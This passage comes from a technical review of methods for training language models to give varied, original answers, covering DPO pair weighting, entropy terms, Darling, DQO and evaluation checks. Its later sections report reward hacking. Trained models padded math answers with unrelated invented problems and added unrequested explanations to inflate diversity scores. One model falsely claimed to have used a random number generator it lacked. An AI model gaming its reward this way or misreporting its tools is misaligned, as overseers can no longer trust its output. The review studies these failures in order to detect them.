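Noise in the scores has a similar effect. If correctness scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, answer B, at 0.8, will fall below the threshold of 0.7 about 16% of the time, while answer A, at 0.9, will fall below it only 2% of the time. B therefore loses its novelty credit more often, and that credit is larger than A's. Averaging several ratings reduces the problem, as does replacing the sharp threshold with a gradual one. For example, novelty credit could rise steadily from zero at a correctness of 0.6 to its full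 value at 0.8.

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error could do. Wrongly rejecting an unusual recipe does the user very little harm, but accepting one that causes food poisoning could be serious. A developer can therefore set a strict threshold for safety and a more lenient one for correctness, and have experts review novel answers that narrowly fail on correctness. The experts' decisions show how often the correctness check rejects correct answers because they are unfamiliar, and can serve as new training data for it.

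### Prompts that should earn no novelty credit

Rewarding novelty on a prompt that has only one right answer can only teach the model to make mistakes or vary its wording. *Forty Shades of Blue* gives the example of a question about Albert Einstein's birthday. Other such prompts include sums, definitions, unit conversions, and requests to copy or reformat a text.

A response shouldn't get credit for novelty when the user needs the standard answer, even if several answers are acceptable, as with questions about medicine, law or an employer's expense rules. The same applies when the user has asked for the usual method or for something the chatbot said earlier.

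Novelty may also matter in only part of an answer. A mathematical problem has one result but often many proofs, so Hu and colleagues can reward unusual formulas while requiring the correct result. Likewise, a teacher might want a new analogy for a well-known fact.

A developer can build this into the reward by giving each training prompt a weight n(x), set to 0 for the kinds of prompt above and 1 for open-ended ones:

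reward = quality + n(x) · gate · novelty

Raters or a classifier can set n(x) before training begins. If they are unsure, 0 is the safer choice, because a mistaken 0 only misses a chance to encourage variety. Responses to prompts with n(x) = 0 can still earn credit for depth and lose it for redundancy. For example, a user asking how to treat a burn does not need an original answer or the same instruction twice, but may benefit from knowing why ice can damage the skin.

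*Forty Shades of Blue* leaves part of this decision until someone uses the model. The model gives one answer in ordinary mode, which has no role instruction, and a varied set of answers in varied mode, which uses six roles. Models trained with excessive diversity weights had 61.6% and 64.5% accuracy in ordinary mode, close to the untrained model's 62.9%, so the damage was mostly confined to varied mode. But someone still has to choose the mode for each prompt, and a system that sent a question about medicine doses to varied mode could return six different doses.

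## Training the model to give varied and good answers

After deciding how to combine the scores, a developer must choose where in training to use them. Developers can encourage variety through the preference pairs, the training objective or the reward. Researchers have tested most of the methods below on models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and have mostly used other models to judge the results.

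### Choosing and weighting pairs

DPO learns only from the pairs it gets, so the simplest way to make answers more varied is to change the pairs. A developer who builds pairs with a reward model usually chooses the highest-scoring answer and rejects the lowest-scoring one. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead set a reward threshold, choose the most unusual answer above it and reject the least unusual answer below it. They then train with DPO as usual.

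Suppose a chatbot answers the car question six times. Two good answers recommend the RAV4, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, and a third recommends the Mazda, with 0.8. Two vague answers also recommend the RAV4, with 0.4 and 0.3, and the last recommends the Rivian that isn't on sale yet, with 0.2. Ordinary selection would pair the best RAV4 answer with the Rivian answer. The new rule pairs the Mazda answer with one of the vague RAV4 answers, so the chatbot learns to suggest the Mazda more often, but it no longer learns that the Rivian is a bad suggestion. Because this rule tends not to reject answers that are bad and unusual, a developer should add some pairs that do, especially for unsafe answers.

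Ismayilzada and colleagues use human creativity ratings to choose the winning answer in each pair, and change only how much each pair counts. They multiply the pair's DPO loss by a weight, which is the sum of the diversity, novelty, surprise and quality scores described earlier. This works like giving extra votes to unusual winners. Suppose raters compare the same two answers twice and disagree. If the weight is 0.8 when the unusual answer wins and 0.2 when the usual one does, DPO fits the data as if 80% of raters had preferred the unusual answer.

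They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B this way. As expected, each model did best on the measure its weights favoured, because the same formulas produced the weights and the test scores. Ordinary DPO on the creativity pairs, without any weights, also beat GPT-4o and other commercial chatbots on the automatic creativity measures, while supervised fine-tuning on highly rated responses did not. This result is more useful for a project with its own ratings, since it suggests that the human ratings account for much of the improvement.

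People also compared the models' answers, but only on a sentence-completion task with four prompts. The 320 comparisons covered 20 pairings of models, about 16 each. Two equally creative models could produce even a 12-to-4 split by chance. The version weighted for novelty, diversity and surprise beat all four models it was compared with, and adding quality to the weights made it do slightly worse. Ismayilzada and colleagues also noticed more unsafe and toxic responses from their models, including to prompts that did not ask for any. They did not measure how often this happened, but it is a good reason to put a separate limit on harm when training for creativity.

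### Giving entropy its own weight

Better pairs don't stop the standard objective from turning a small majority into near certainty. Slocum and colleagues address this by splitting the KL penalty into its two parts. They maximise

average reward + η · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the policy's entropy, the average of −log π(y | x) over its answers. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log π_ref(y | x) over the same answers. If η (eta) equals β, the two terms add up to the usual penalty. The best policy is

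π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(β/η) · e^(r(x, y)/η)

In the earlier example where 80% of raters preferred one of two answers, the odds of the chatbot giving that answer were about a million to 1 at β = 0.1. Raising η to 0.2 reduces the odds to about 1,000 to 1, and raising it to 0.5 reduces them to 16 to 1. At η = 1, the odds are 4 to 1, matching the raters' split. Slocum and colleagues got the best results between these extremes, because quality began to suffer at high values of η.

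With a higher η, the ideal policy is the one DPO would produce, but with each answer's probability raised to the power β/η and then rescaled. The usual sampling temperature does something similar to each word separately, which is riskier because one improbable word can make the rest of the answer incoherent. In one example, a DPO model at temperature 1.4 wrote that a doctor "felded" her sibling's hand, and then produced fragments of computer code. With η at twice β, the new method's stories were also more varied than DPO's usual ones, but they stayed readable.

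For their main comparison, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on human preferences and paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures. On all nine pairs, their method gave a better trade-off than changing the temperature, and on six it beat every sampling method they tried. On the hardest grade-school mathematics problems, with 128 attempts per problem, it outperformed DPO by 10%. Ordinary DPO was better on easy problems, because a model that already knows the right approach gains nothing by trying others.

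The method may not transfer well between models. *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (Pan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared the method with others on four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method produced the least diverse output, and on both Llama models the quality of its output fell below that of the model before training.

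Pan and colleagues' method maximises entropy on condition that the average reward is at least as high as standard training would achieve. The best policy is then proportional to e^(λr), where λ sets how strongly reward counts, and the formula no longer includes the reference model. Two answers with the same reward get the same probability, however unusual one of them is. This removes typicality bias that comes from the reference model, but not any that the reward model has learned. It also removes a safeguard, since the reference model gives nonsense a low probability even when the reward model gives it too high a reward. Pan and colleagues report more diversity than standard training in every setting they tried. They started from finished chatbots and went through the data only once, so their models probably stayed fairly close to those chatbots.

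### Darling, step by step

Li and colleagues designed a reward that depends on whether two answers would mean the same thing to a user, which the methods described so far don't check. Their method, Darling, samples eight answers to each prompt and uses a classifier to decide which are equivalent. It then multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers it differs from.

The earlier example had four jokes about programming, two of which used the same pun on "bug". The diversity values were 2/3, 2/3, 1 and 1. The next table adds invented quality scores and shows each joke's advantage over the group's average reward.

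| Joke | Quality | Diversity | Product | Advantage under Darling | Advantage on quality alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bug joke | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.60 | +0.07 | +0.23 |
| Second bug joke | 0.8 | 2/3 | 0.53 | 0.00 | +0.13 |
| Third joke | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Fourth joke | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | −0.23 | −0.38 |

If training used only quality scores, it would mainly reinforce the bug pun. Darling reinforces the third joke most and leaves the likelihood of the second bug joke unchanged. The fourth joke still becomes less likely, because its difference from the others doesn't make up for its low quality. The quality scores must be positive for the multiplication to work. Otherwise, a duplicate with a score of −0.9 would end up with −0.6, so the model would be penalised less for repeating a bad answer.

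Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 requests from real users, and ran other methods on the same model for comparison. In the next table, GPT-4o picked the winners for AlpacaEval. The creative-writing rating works like a chess rating and is based on judgments by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Training | AlpacaEval wins | Creative-writing rating | Different answers on NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
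| None beyond the released model | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| Quality only | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| Diverse preference pairs | 43.5% | 639 | 4.34 |
| Quality, with more reward for unlikely answers | 45.6% | 724 | 3.53 |
| Darling | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |

Training on quality alone removed about 60% of the model's variety. Darling kept all of it and also scored higher on quality. Before either training, Llama 3.3 70B gave 2.95 different answers and had an AlpacaEval win rate of 44.6%. Quality-only training changed these figures to 2.31 and 73.3%, while Darling raised them to 4.26 and 80.4%.

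Part of the improvement comes from Darling leaving out a step in standard GRPO, which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four answers score 0.70, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.71, dividing turns these tiny differences into advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1, so training reacts to what may be noise. Li and colleagues also tested quality-only training without the division.

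| Reward | Divides by the standard deviation | AlpacaEval wins | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | Yes | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| Quality only | No | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| Quality times diversity | Yes | 51.6% | 3.35 |
| Quality times diversity | No | 55.2% | 5.49 |

Dropping the division accounts for more than half of Darling's advantage over standard GRPO in AlpacaEval wins. It adds little variety by itself but makes the diversity reward far more effective.

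No people judged the finished models' answers. The count of different answers is not fully independent of the training, because the classifier that gave the reward and the classifier that counted the answers learned from the same human labels. If both mistake a certain kind of rewording for a new answer, the model could be rewarded for it in training and then get a higher count because of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings offer some independent support, since Darling did best against similarly rated models on being interesting, being original and avoiding clichés.

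Darling also helped with mathematics, where Llama 3.3 70B, instead of people, labelled which solutions were equivalent. On four sets of competition problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with Darling got 26.9% right on the first attempt, compared with 23.4% after quality-only training. With 128 attempts per problem, it solved 61.0%, versus 53.4%.

### Distances in meaning and in wording

A yes-or-no classifier doesn't measure how different two answers are. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues measure distance in meaning instead in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), and show why the average distance is a poor reward. Suppose the distance is 0 for identical answers, 1 for unrelated ones and 2 for opposites. Four unrelated answers average 1, but two copies of one answer and two copies of its opposite average 1.33, so the reward would favour the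 set with only two ideas.

Their method, DQO, uses a determinant. It represents each answer as a list of numbers of length 1 and puts the similarities between all the answers in a square table, L. For two answers with similarity c, the determinant of L is 1 − c², which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they are unrelated. For a larger group, it is the squared volume of the shape that the answers span in the space of meanings. One duplicate flattens the shape and makes the volume zero. Because the reward uses the logarithm of the determinant, a duplicate would then produce a reward of minus infinity, so Chen and colleagues add 1 to each entry on the table's diagonal. Each answer's diversity reward is

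log [det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I)]

where I is the identity matrix and L₋ᵢ is the table without answer i. If a chatbot recommends Tokyo twice in identical words and an unrelated city once, each Tokyo answer gets log 1.5, or 0.41, and the other gets log 2, or 0.69. A weight, which Chen and colleagues usually set to 1, controls how much this counts relative to quality.

To test the idea, researchers asked each model 100 times to recommend a city to visit. After ordinary training, the model named Tokyo 97 times and New York three times. A reward for average distance produced four cities, with New Orleans and Asheville making up 85 of the answers. A reward based on the determinant produced 11 cities, though the three most common still made up 86 of the answers.

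On general tasks the gains were smaller. Chen and colleagues trained models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy on one attempt was about the same as after ordinary training (76.3% and 76.8%), while the share of problems solved in ten attempts rose from 87.9% to 91.2%. On instruction following, the average reward rose from 5.65 to 5.92. This improvement is doubtful, because the paper elsewhere gives 6.56 for what seems to be the same model, and that discrepancy is larger than the gain. The score also comes from a reward model rather than people. People who compared answers to 18 prompts agreed with GPT-4o-mini that DQO's were more varied.

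Other rewards work word by word. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) adds a small network that tries to predict the language model's internal state after each new token. The worse the prediction, the larger the bonus for that token, but the language model's most probable token gets no bonus. The small network learns during training, so the bonus shrinks for choices the language model makes often.

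Sun and colleagues tested this on summaries, with a reward model trained on human preferences. On four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the share of distinct word sequences was 15% to 40% higher than after ordinary training, and the reward was about the same or slightly higher. The average similarity in meaning between summaries of the same text fell by only 2% to 4%, so most of the extra variety was in the wording. This is partly unavoidable, since good summaries of the same text have to say similar things. All four models still used fewer distinct word sequences than before training on preferences.

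### Training one model to play several roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* takes its name from a test in which researchers asked a model 100 times to name a shade of blue. Qwen3-8B named about 18 different shades, and the version trained to play six numbered roles named 40. The researchers also retrained Qwen3-8B with two of the rival methods. The next table gives average accuracy on seven standard tests and, for four kinds of open-ended task, the average distance in meaning between answers.

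| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Everyday requests | NoveltyBench | Research hypotheses | Ideas for papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 62.9% | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Darling | 57.9% | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Diverse preference pairs | 66.2% | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Six roles with a quality gate | 73.2% | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.18 |

The roles greatly increased variety on three of the four tasks but made almost no difference to ideas for papers. Darling's variety figure was high on that task, but its quality fell sharply, from 4.25 to 2.33. The roles also lowered quality in some settings. When the researchers let the model reason before answering, the roles raised the distance on everyday requests to 0.91, but the quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

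The improvement in accuracy is probably smaller than it looks. Two multiple-choice tests account for 8.7 of the 10.3 points, and some of the original scores suggest that the models had trouble answering in the expected form. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored only 16% on a test with four options per question, where guessing would give 25%. Training may have corrected the form of the answers rather than added knowledge.

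The ranking of the methods is uncertain too. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, Darling beat diverse preference pairs on both quality and variety, but here it was less accurate and gave less varied answers to everyday requests. Researchers usually know how to tune their own method best. The tests of variety also gave every model the role instructions, although only one method trains a model to use them.

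Measuring distance in meaning can miss some kinds of repetition, as a set of answers printed in the paper shows. Asked for a well-received book, the original model recommended *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles each recommended a different book, but four of these were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. A reader who saw the whole list would probably notice that the model was varying one kind of title.

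### Where people's judgment enters

These methods vary widely in how much human judgment they use. The table leaves out judgments that may have gone into a ready-made reward model, because a developer who downloads one has no control over them.

| Method | What people judged | What software judged |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse preference pairs (Lanchantin and colleagues) | Nothing directly | Which answers are good, and which are unusual |
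| Weighted pairs (Ismayilzada and colleagues) | Which response was more creative, and 320 comparisons in the final test | Novelty, diversity, surprise and most of the test results |
| Separate entropy weight (Slocum and colleagues) | Which of two answers was better, in the training data | Quality and variety in the tests |
| Entropy with a quality condition (Pan and colleagues) | Nothing directly | The training labels and the test results |
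| Darling (Li and colleagues) | Which open-ended answers were equivalent | Quality, and which mathematical solutions were equivalent |
| DQO (Chen and colleagues) | Variety for 18 prompts, as a check | Quality and variety in training and most tests |
| Bonus for surprising tokens (Sun and colleagues) | Which summary was better, and the variety of answers to 25 prompts | Novelty in training |
| Six roles (*Forty Shades of Blue*) | Nothing directly | Quality and variety |

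Only Ismayilzada and colleagues trained on human ratings of anything close to originality, and the rated responses were written by people. None of the eight methods used human ratings of depth. A project that collects separate scores for novelty, depth and redundancy would therefore be using an approach these studies have not tested.

The methods still suggest where such scores could be used. Judgments of whether one answer adds anything to another fit directly into Darling, because its diversity reward is based on that question. Novelty scores could replace the automatic signals in the weighted pairs, which would suit a developer who has a fixed set of answers and cannot keep sampling new ones during training. Depth scores belong in the quality reward, since a deep answer is just as useful when the chatbot's other answers are also deep. With any of these methods, people should compare the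 finished model with the old one without knowing which is which. Most of these studies used an AI judge instead.

### Repetition inside a conversation

Suppose a user has already heard that a hybrid saves fuel in town and now asks about winter tyres. The chatbot samples four replies, and one of them explains again how hybrids save fuel. Darling compares the replies only with each other, so it gives this one the highest diversity score. DQO and the six roles have the same limitation, because all these methods treat the earlier conversation as a fixed prompt and focus on how the possible next replies differ.

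More varied answers can still make a chatbot less likely to give the same answer when a user asks it to try again. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) analyses a model that ignores its earlier attempts and draws each new one from the same probabilities q. The chance that two attempts match is Σ q(y)². With two possible answers at probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, attempts match 52% of the time. If training sharpens these to 0.98 and 0.02, they match 96% of the time. A real chatbot can read its earlier answers, so it may repeat itself less. The argument also doesn't cover the chatbot that adds the same reminder about a test drive to answers on different subjects.

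The reward model must read the earlier turns, but that may not be enough. In ordinary training, those turns come from a dataset and often contain another chatbot's replies. If that chatbot never mentioned test drives, there is no repetition for the reward model to penalize when a reply includes the reminder. The habit becomes visible only when the chatbot being trained also wrote the earlier replies. The developer can arrange this by having the chatbot talk with a simulated user.

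*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a model that often began its replies with "Okay". The researchers tried training it over several turns with a simulated user, but this alone did not stop the reward hacking. The reward kept rising while results on a separate test, MindEval, first improved and then got worse. The model also used some of the same tricks as in single-turn training, such as asking several questions at once. Adding penalties for these patterns as they appeared helped in both single-turn and multi-turn training.

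Other projects penalise repetition directly. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) includes a reward for not repeating earlier turns. In one example, two simulated colleagues plan a team activity. With the reward, every turn adds a detail and they finish within 12 turns, whereas without it they spend turns 14 to 19 exchanging the same two messages of thanks. A single example doesn't show how common this problem is.

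*IntentRL* (2026) trains an agent to ask clarifying questions before starting a research task. The training method scores each turn separately and penalises questions that are repetitive, insignificant or off-topic. A question earns credit for its content only if it avoids these faults. One advantage of scoring each turn, rather than the whole conversation, is that it identifies which question was repeated.

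The reward can also fall gradually as a reply becomes more similar to earlier turns. *PEER* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025; not the team behind *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*) trains an emotional-support chatbot this way, lowering a reply's reward if it is too similar to the conversation so far or to the other sampled replies. Twenty trained annotators labelled the data beforehand. They judged reasoning steps written by GPT-4o and compared GPT-4o's replies with the original ones, but they did not label repetition. Wang and colleagues report more empathetic replies with no loss of diversity. Similarity to the whole conversation is a crude measure of unwanted repetition, since a supportive reply often needs to reuse the user's own words. Comparing a reply only with the chatbot's earlier turns would avoid penalising that.

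Counting repeated words is even cruder. *HAPO* (2025), a method for shortening mathematical reasoning, tested a penalty equal to the share of each answer's tokens that lie in repeated three-token sequences. Answers became shorter, but accuracy fell by about 5% to 9% on three tests. The researchers suspect that the penalty was too strong. A worked solution also has to repeat expressions and phrases to be clear, so much of what the penalty removed was probably not redundant.

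Human labels are a better starting point, because people agree fairly well on which turns are redundant. A developer could train a classifier on such labels, have the chatbot hold conversations of ten or so turns with a simulated user, and give each reply the reward

quality − w · P(redundant | earlier turns, reply)

where P is the classifier's estimate and w sets the size of the penalty. The labels should include cases where the user asks to hear something again, so that the classifier learns to allow them.

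With GRPO, this penalty works only if the sampled replies differ in how much they repeat. If all of them end with the reminder about the test drive, they all lose the same amount, and subtracting the group's average cancels the penalty. Before using GRPO, the developer can delete the reminder from some replies by hand and train the chatbot on these until it sometimes leaves the reminder out unprompted.

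As of December 2026, no leading laboratory seems to have published how it trains its own chatbot to be original or avoid repeating itself. Researchers at Meta worked on Darling and researchers at Baidu developed the bonus for surprising tokens, but both papers describe experiments on openly available models. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the large commercial chatbots use any of these methods.

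## How training comes to reward superficial variety, and how to detect it

A diversity reward is based on a measure of how much two answers differ, so a model can raise it through any difference the measure counts. A new idea would count, but changing the wording or adding a paragraph of irrelevant text is usually easier. Researchers have documented several cases of models doing this, mostly in small models and while testing simpler versions of their own methods.

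### Counting new words

Darling uses a classifier to determine whether two answers would mean the same thing to a user. Li and colleagues also tried a signal that takes less compute: the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appear in none of the other answers to the prompt. "Try the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid" and "I would suggest a RAV4 Hybrid from Toyota" share no four-word sequence, so both would get full credit for diversity even though they recommend the same car.

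The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. All three trained versions leave out the division by the standard deviation, so they differ only in the reward.

| Reward | AlpacaEval wins | Arena-Hard wins, creative writing | Different answers on NoveltyBench | Distinct four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 | 93.9% |
| Quality only | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 | 94.1% |
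| Quality times new four-word sequences | 53.8% | 71.9% | 3.59 | 95.6% |
| Quality times difference in meaning (Darling) | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 | 96.0% |

GPT-4o rated quality about the same under both diversity rewards. But the model trained with the word-sequence reward gave 3.59 different answers on average, compared with 5.49 for Darling. The classifier that counted the answers learned from the same labels as Darling's reward classifier. A developer who checked only quality would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

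Counting distinct word sequences would not have revealed it either, because a model can vary its wording without adding ideas. Training on quality alone removed more than half of the different answers, yet the share of distinct four-word sequences barely moved. In Llama 3.3 70B, standard quality-only training raised that share from 91.7% to 94.6% while the number of different answers fell by about a fifth. Darling also produced slightly more distinct sequences than training that rewarded them directly, since new ideas usually bring new wording.

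### Text that the quality check ignores

In mathematics, the word-sequence reward did more obvious damage. The grading program checked only the final answer, so the model could write anything else without penalty. Li and colleagues found that it often switched to another language or added remarks about how hard the problem was. After solving one geometry problem, it discussed which parts had been tough, what it had learned, what similar problems might look like and how difficult it would rate this one.

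On four sets of competition problems, this model got 22.5% right on the first attempt, compared with 23.4% after training on correctness alone and 26.9% with Darling. The 0.9-point drop from correctness-only training could be chance, since three of the four sets have only 30 problems. But the extra text didn't help the model find better solutions.

Measuring distance in meaning instead of wording does not prevent this. Chen and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they trained a model on grade-school problems with DQO and a reward for the correct final answer. Asked how many coins a girl had, the model correctly answered 110, then wrote out an unrelated multiple-choice question about powers of five and started to solve it. Because the unrelated question could be different every time, it made the answers look far apart in meaning.

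Chen and colleagues tried to stop this by multiplying the diversity reward by the similarity between the answer and the prompt, but the model learned to add text that was only superficially relevant. In one answer, it correctly worked out how many hours a man called Bobby spent on lunches and breaks, then made up and solved a problem about how long he walks his dog.

They solved the problem with a reward model that scored the whole answer, so irrelevant text lowered the quality score. A quality gate has the same weakness if it checks only the final answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* applies penalties for length, language and formatting, and also removes a model's hidden reasoning before measuring diversity, so differences that the user never sees earn no reward.

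Even a reward model that reads everything can't prevent a loss of quality if diversity is weighted too heavily. DQO limits the penalty for duplicates by adding a number γ (gamma), normally 1, to the diagonal of the similarity table. The determinant for two answers with similarity c is then (1 + γ)² − c². At γ = 1, two unrelated answers score 0.29 higher than two identical ones (log(4/3)). At γ = 0.1, the gap is 1.75 (log(1.21/0.21)), about six times as large. When Chen and colleagues lowered γ from 1 to 0.1 on an instruction-following task, the share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 69% to 96%, but the average quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

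### When a new explanation counts as a new answer

The earlier example of the wallet shopper who wanted one shop and no reasoning is harder to judge because the trained model's answers are sensible. Before training, Llama 3.3 70B answered "Amazon" all four times, with no explanation. After training with Darling, it answered Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy, and gave roughly 30 to 60 words of reasons each time.

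The model added some real variety by naming three shops instead of one, but its reasons don't count as variety because the shopper had asked it to leave them out. Counting the second Bellroy answer as new would be reasonable only if the shopper had asked for reasons as well as shops.

The classifier can't make this distinction because its input includes the two answers but not the prompt. Training could therefore encourage the model to add explanations. If the classifier labels the two Bellroy answers as equivalent, each has a diversity value of 2/3. If it labels them as different because they give different reasons, each has a value of 1, which raises its reward by half. A developer could reduce this risk by adding the prompt to the classifier's input and labelling pairs in which the user asked for a short answer.

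Li and colleagues give two similar examples. When asked to pick a number between 1 and 100, the original model chose 53 four times, while the trained one chose 53, 73, 67 and 53. In three of its four answers, the trained model claimed to have used a cryptographically strong random number generator. It had no such tool, so the claim was false as well as unnecessary. When asked for a random animal, the original model always said quokka, while the trained one said axolotl, quokka, quokka and narwhal. In all three examples, training increased the number of different answers from one to three, and the rest of the apparent variety came from the explanations.

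AI judges can also reward superficial differences. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate the diversity of answers to general instructions, it gave 0.4 to the ordinary model and 0.8 to the one trained with DQO, partly because of its varied formatting and lists. For short stories, it praised differences in the characters' names and professions, although new names alone don't make two stories functionally different.

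Chen and colleagues report that people's ratings of diversity on 18 prompts correlated highly with the AI judge's. The scores they published correlate at only about 0.41, and with so few prompts the true correlation could be close to zero. Both people and the judge usually preferred DQO, so the judge was useful for identifying which model was more varied overall, but much less reliable for identifying the prompts on which it was more varied.

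### What a similarity score should be compared with

When variety is measured by similarity in meaning, it is also hard to decide how much similarity is too much. Jiang and colleagues had 25 models answer 100 open-ended prompts 50 times each. The average similarity in meaning between a model's answers to the same prompt was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

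For comparison, Jiang and colleagues paired answers at random from the whole collection, and these pairs had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. But in almost every pair, the two answers responded to different prompts. A blurb for an invented religion will naturally differ from an explanation of what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen.

Seeking a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked how similar two answers to the same prompt are when they express different ideas, such as comparing time to a river or to a thief. Using answers from 43 of the original study's models, they identified different ideas in two ways. For 15 prompts, a language model read the answers and labelled the main idea of each. For 50 prompts, an algorithm grouped the answers by similarity, and the researchers compared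 answers from different groups.

| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Any two answers from one model (Jiang and colleagues) | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, labelled by a language model (Schaeffer and colleagues) | 54% | 20% |
| Different groups, found by an algorithm (Schaeffer and colleagues) | 61% | 32% |

A similarity above 0.8 therefore does not prove that two answers express the same idea. The 20% figure is probably the better estimate, because the algorithm can put two wordings of the same idea in different groups, which makes different ideas look more alike than they are.

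Some excess similarity remains. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the models' answers exceed 0.8 between 1.9 and 3.1 times as often as answers with different ideas do. This ratio may be inexact, because Jiang and colleagues describe the 61% as a share of pairs, but their chart seems to count prompts by their average similarity. If so, the ratio compares averages with individual pairs. Other figures also point to excess similarity. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 newer models on requests for metaphors, answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, compared with a median of 0.70 to 0.72 for different ideas.

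They also dispute the original study's best-known example, in which answers to a request for a metaphor about time seemed to form two clusters, one around a river and the other around a weaver. When a language model labelled the original answers, 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving, while the rest used many rare comparisons. This corrects the description, but the answers still varied little. Time was among the least varied of the 12 metaphor topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so the example overstates how concentrated the answers usually are.

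Neither study shows whether people's answers would be more varied than models'. The river is an ancient metaphor, and most people asked the same question might choose it too. Jiang and colleagues did not collect human answers to their prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a pilot with three prompts but discarded it because they suspected that AI had written most of the answers. Jiang and colleagues now word their paper more cautiously than the version Schaeffer and colleagues quote, and say that the random pairs are not a matched baseline. The evidence supports the claim that models repeat ideas more than a shared prompt would explain, but it doesn't yet show how much more they repeat them than people do.

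### Models that vary more than people

More variety is not always closer to what people produce. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures this with a collision ratio, R:

R = probability that two of the model's answers match / probability that two people's answers match

If the ratio R is above 1, the model repeats itself more than people repeat each other, and if it is below 1, the model is more varied. Suppose 40% of people recommend a Toyota, 30% a Mazda, 20% a Honda and 10% a Kia. Two people then match with probability 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 0.30. A chatbot that recommends the Toyota 90% of the time and the Mazda otherwise matches itself with probability 0.82, so R is about 2.7. A chatbot that picks evenly among ten cars matches itself with probability 0.10, so R is about 0.33. For longer answers, which rarely match exactly, average similarity replaces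 the probability of a match.

The researchers tested four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. On questions from three large social surveys, three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where the measure compared the structure of the programs, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64. At least one model therefore wrote more varied programs than people did, and a diversity reward would have moved it further from the human level. Fine-tuning on enough human answers moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it.

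Extra variety can come from mistakes. The human programs had all passed their tests, but the comparison included model programs that were only well formed, so some of the variety behind ratios below 1 may have come from programs that did not work. A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee good answers. A chatbot that recommended four discontinued cars in the proportions 40, 30, 20 and 10 would match the crowd's ratio exactly without naming any of the same cars.

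### Checking a trained model

These cases suggest checks for a model trained to be more original or varied. Before training, the developer sets aside perhaps 200 open-ended prompts. After training, it samples ten answers to each prompt from both the old and new models, using the same settings. It should decide in advance what counts as failure, because with this many measurements at least one will probably improve.

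| Check | Result that fails the new model |
|---|---|
| Count ideas instead of words | It gives no more different ideas than the old model, whatever the word counts or similarity scores show. |
| Compare with human answers to the same prompts | It repeats itself as much more than people as the old model did, or it is more varied than people only because of ideas that raters consider poor. |
| Strip the padding and count again | Most of the increase in ideas disappears. |
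| Retest correctness and safety | Average accuracy falls, or unsafe answers become more common, by more than the limit set in advance. |
| Show people sets of answers blind | They don't find the new model's sets more useful more often than chance would explain. |
| Compare with prompting alone | The old model gives as many good ideas when prompted for variety, at no greater running cost. |

To count ideas, people who see the prompt but don't know which model wrote the answers can sort each set of ten into groups that express the same idea. A classifier can do this for more prompts, but it shouldn't be the one used in training. Li and colleagues' classifier agreed with human labels on 78% of 100 test pairs, and it may make more errors on answers written to score well on it. The developer can test for this by checking how often the classifier labels pairs as different when people consider them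 equivalent. If that happens on 15% of the old model's equivalent pairs and 40% of the new model's, much of the apparent improvement comes from the classifier's mistakes. With 200 prompts, if the difference between the two models has a standard deviation of 2 ideas across prompts, the average difference has a margin of error of about 0.3 ideas.

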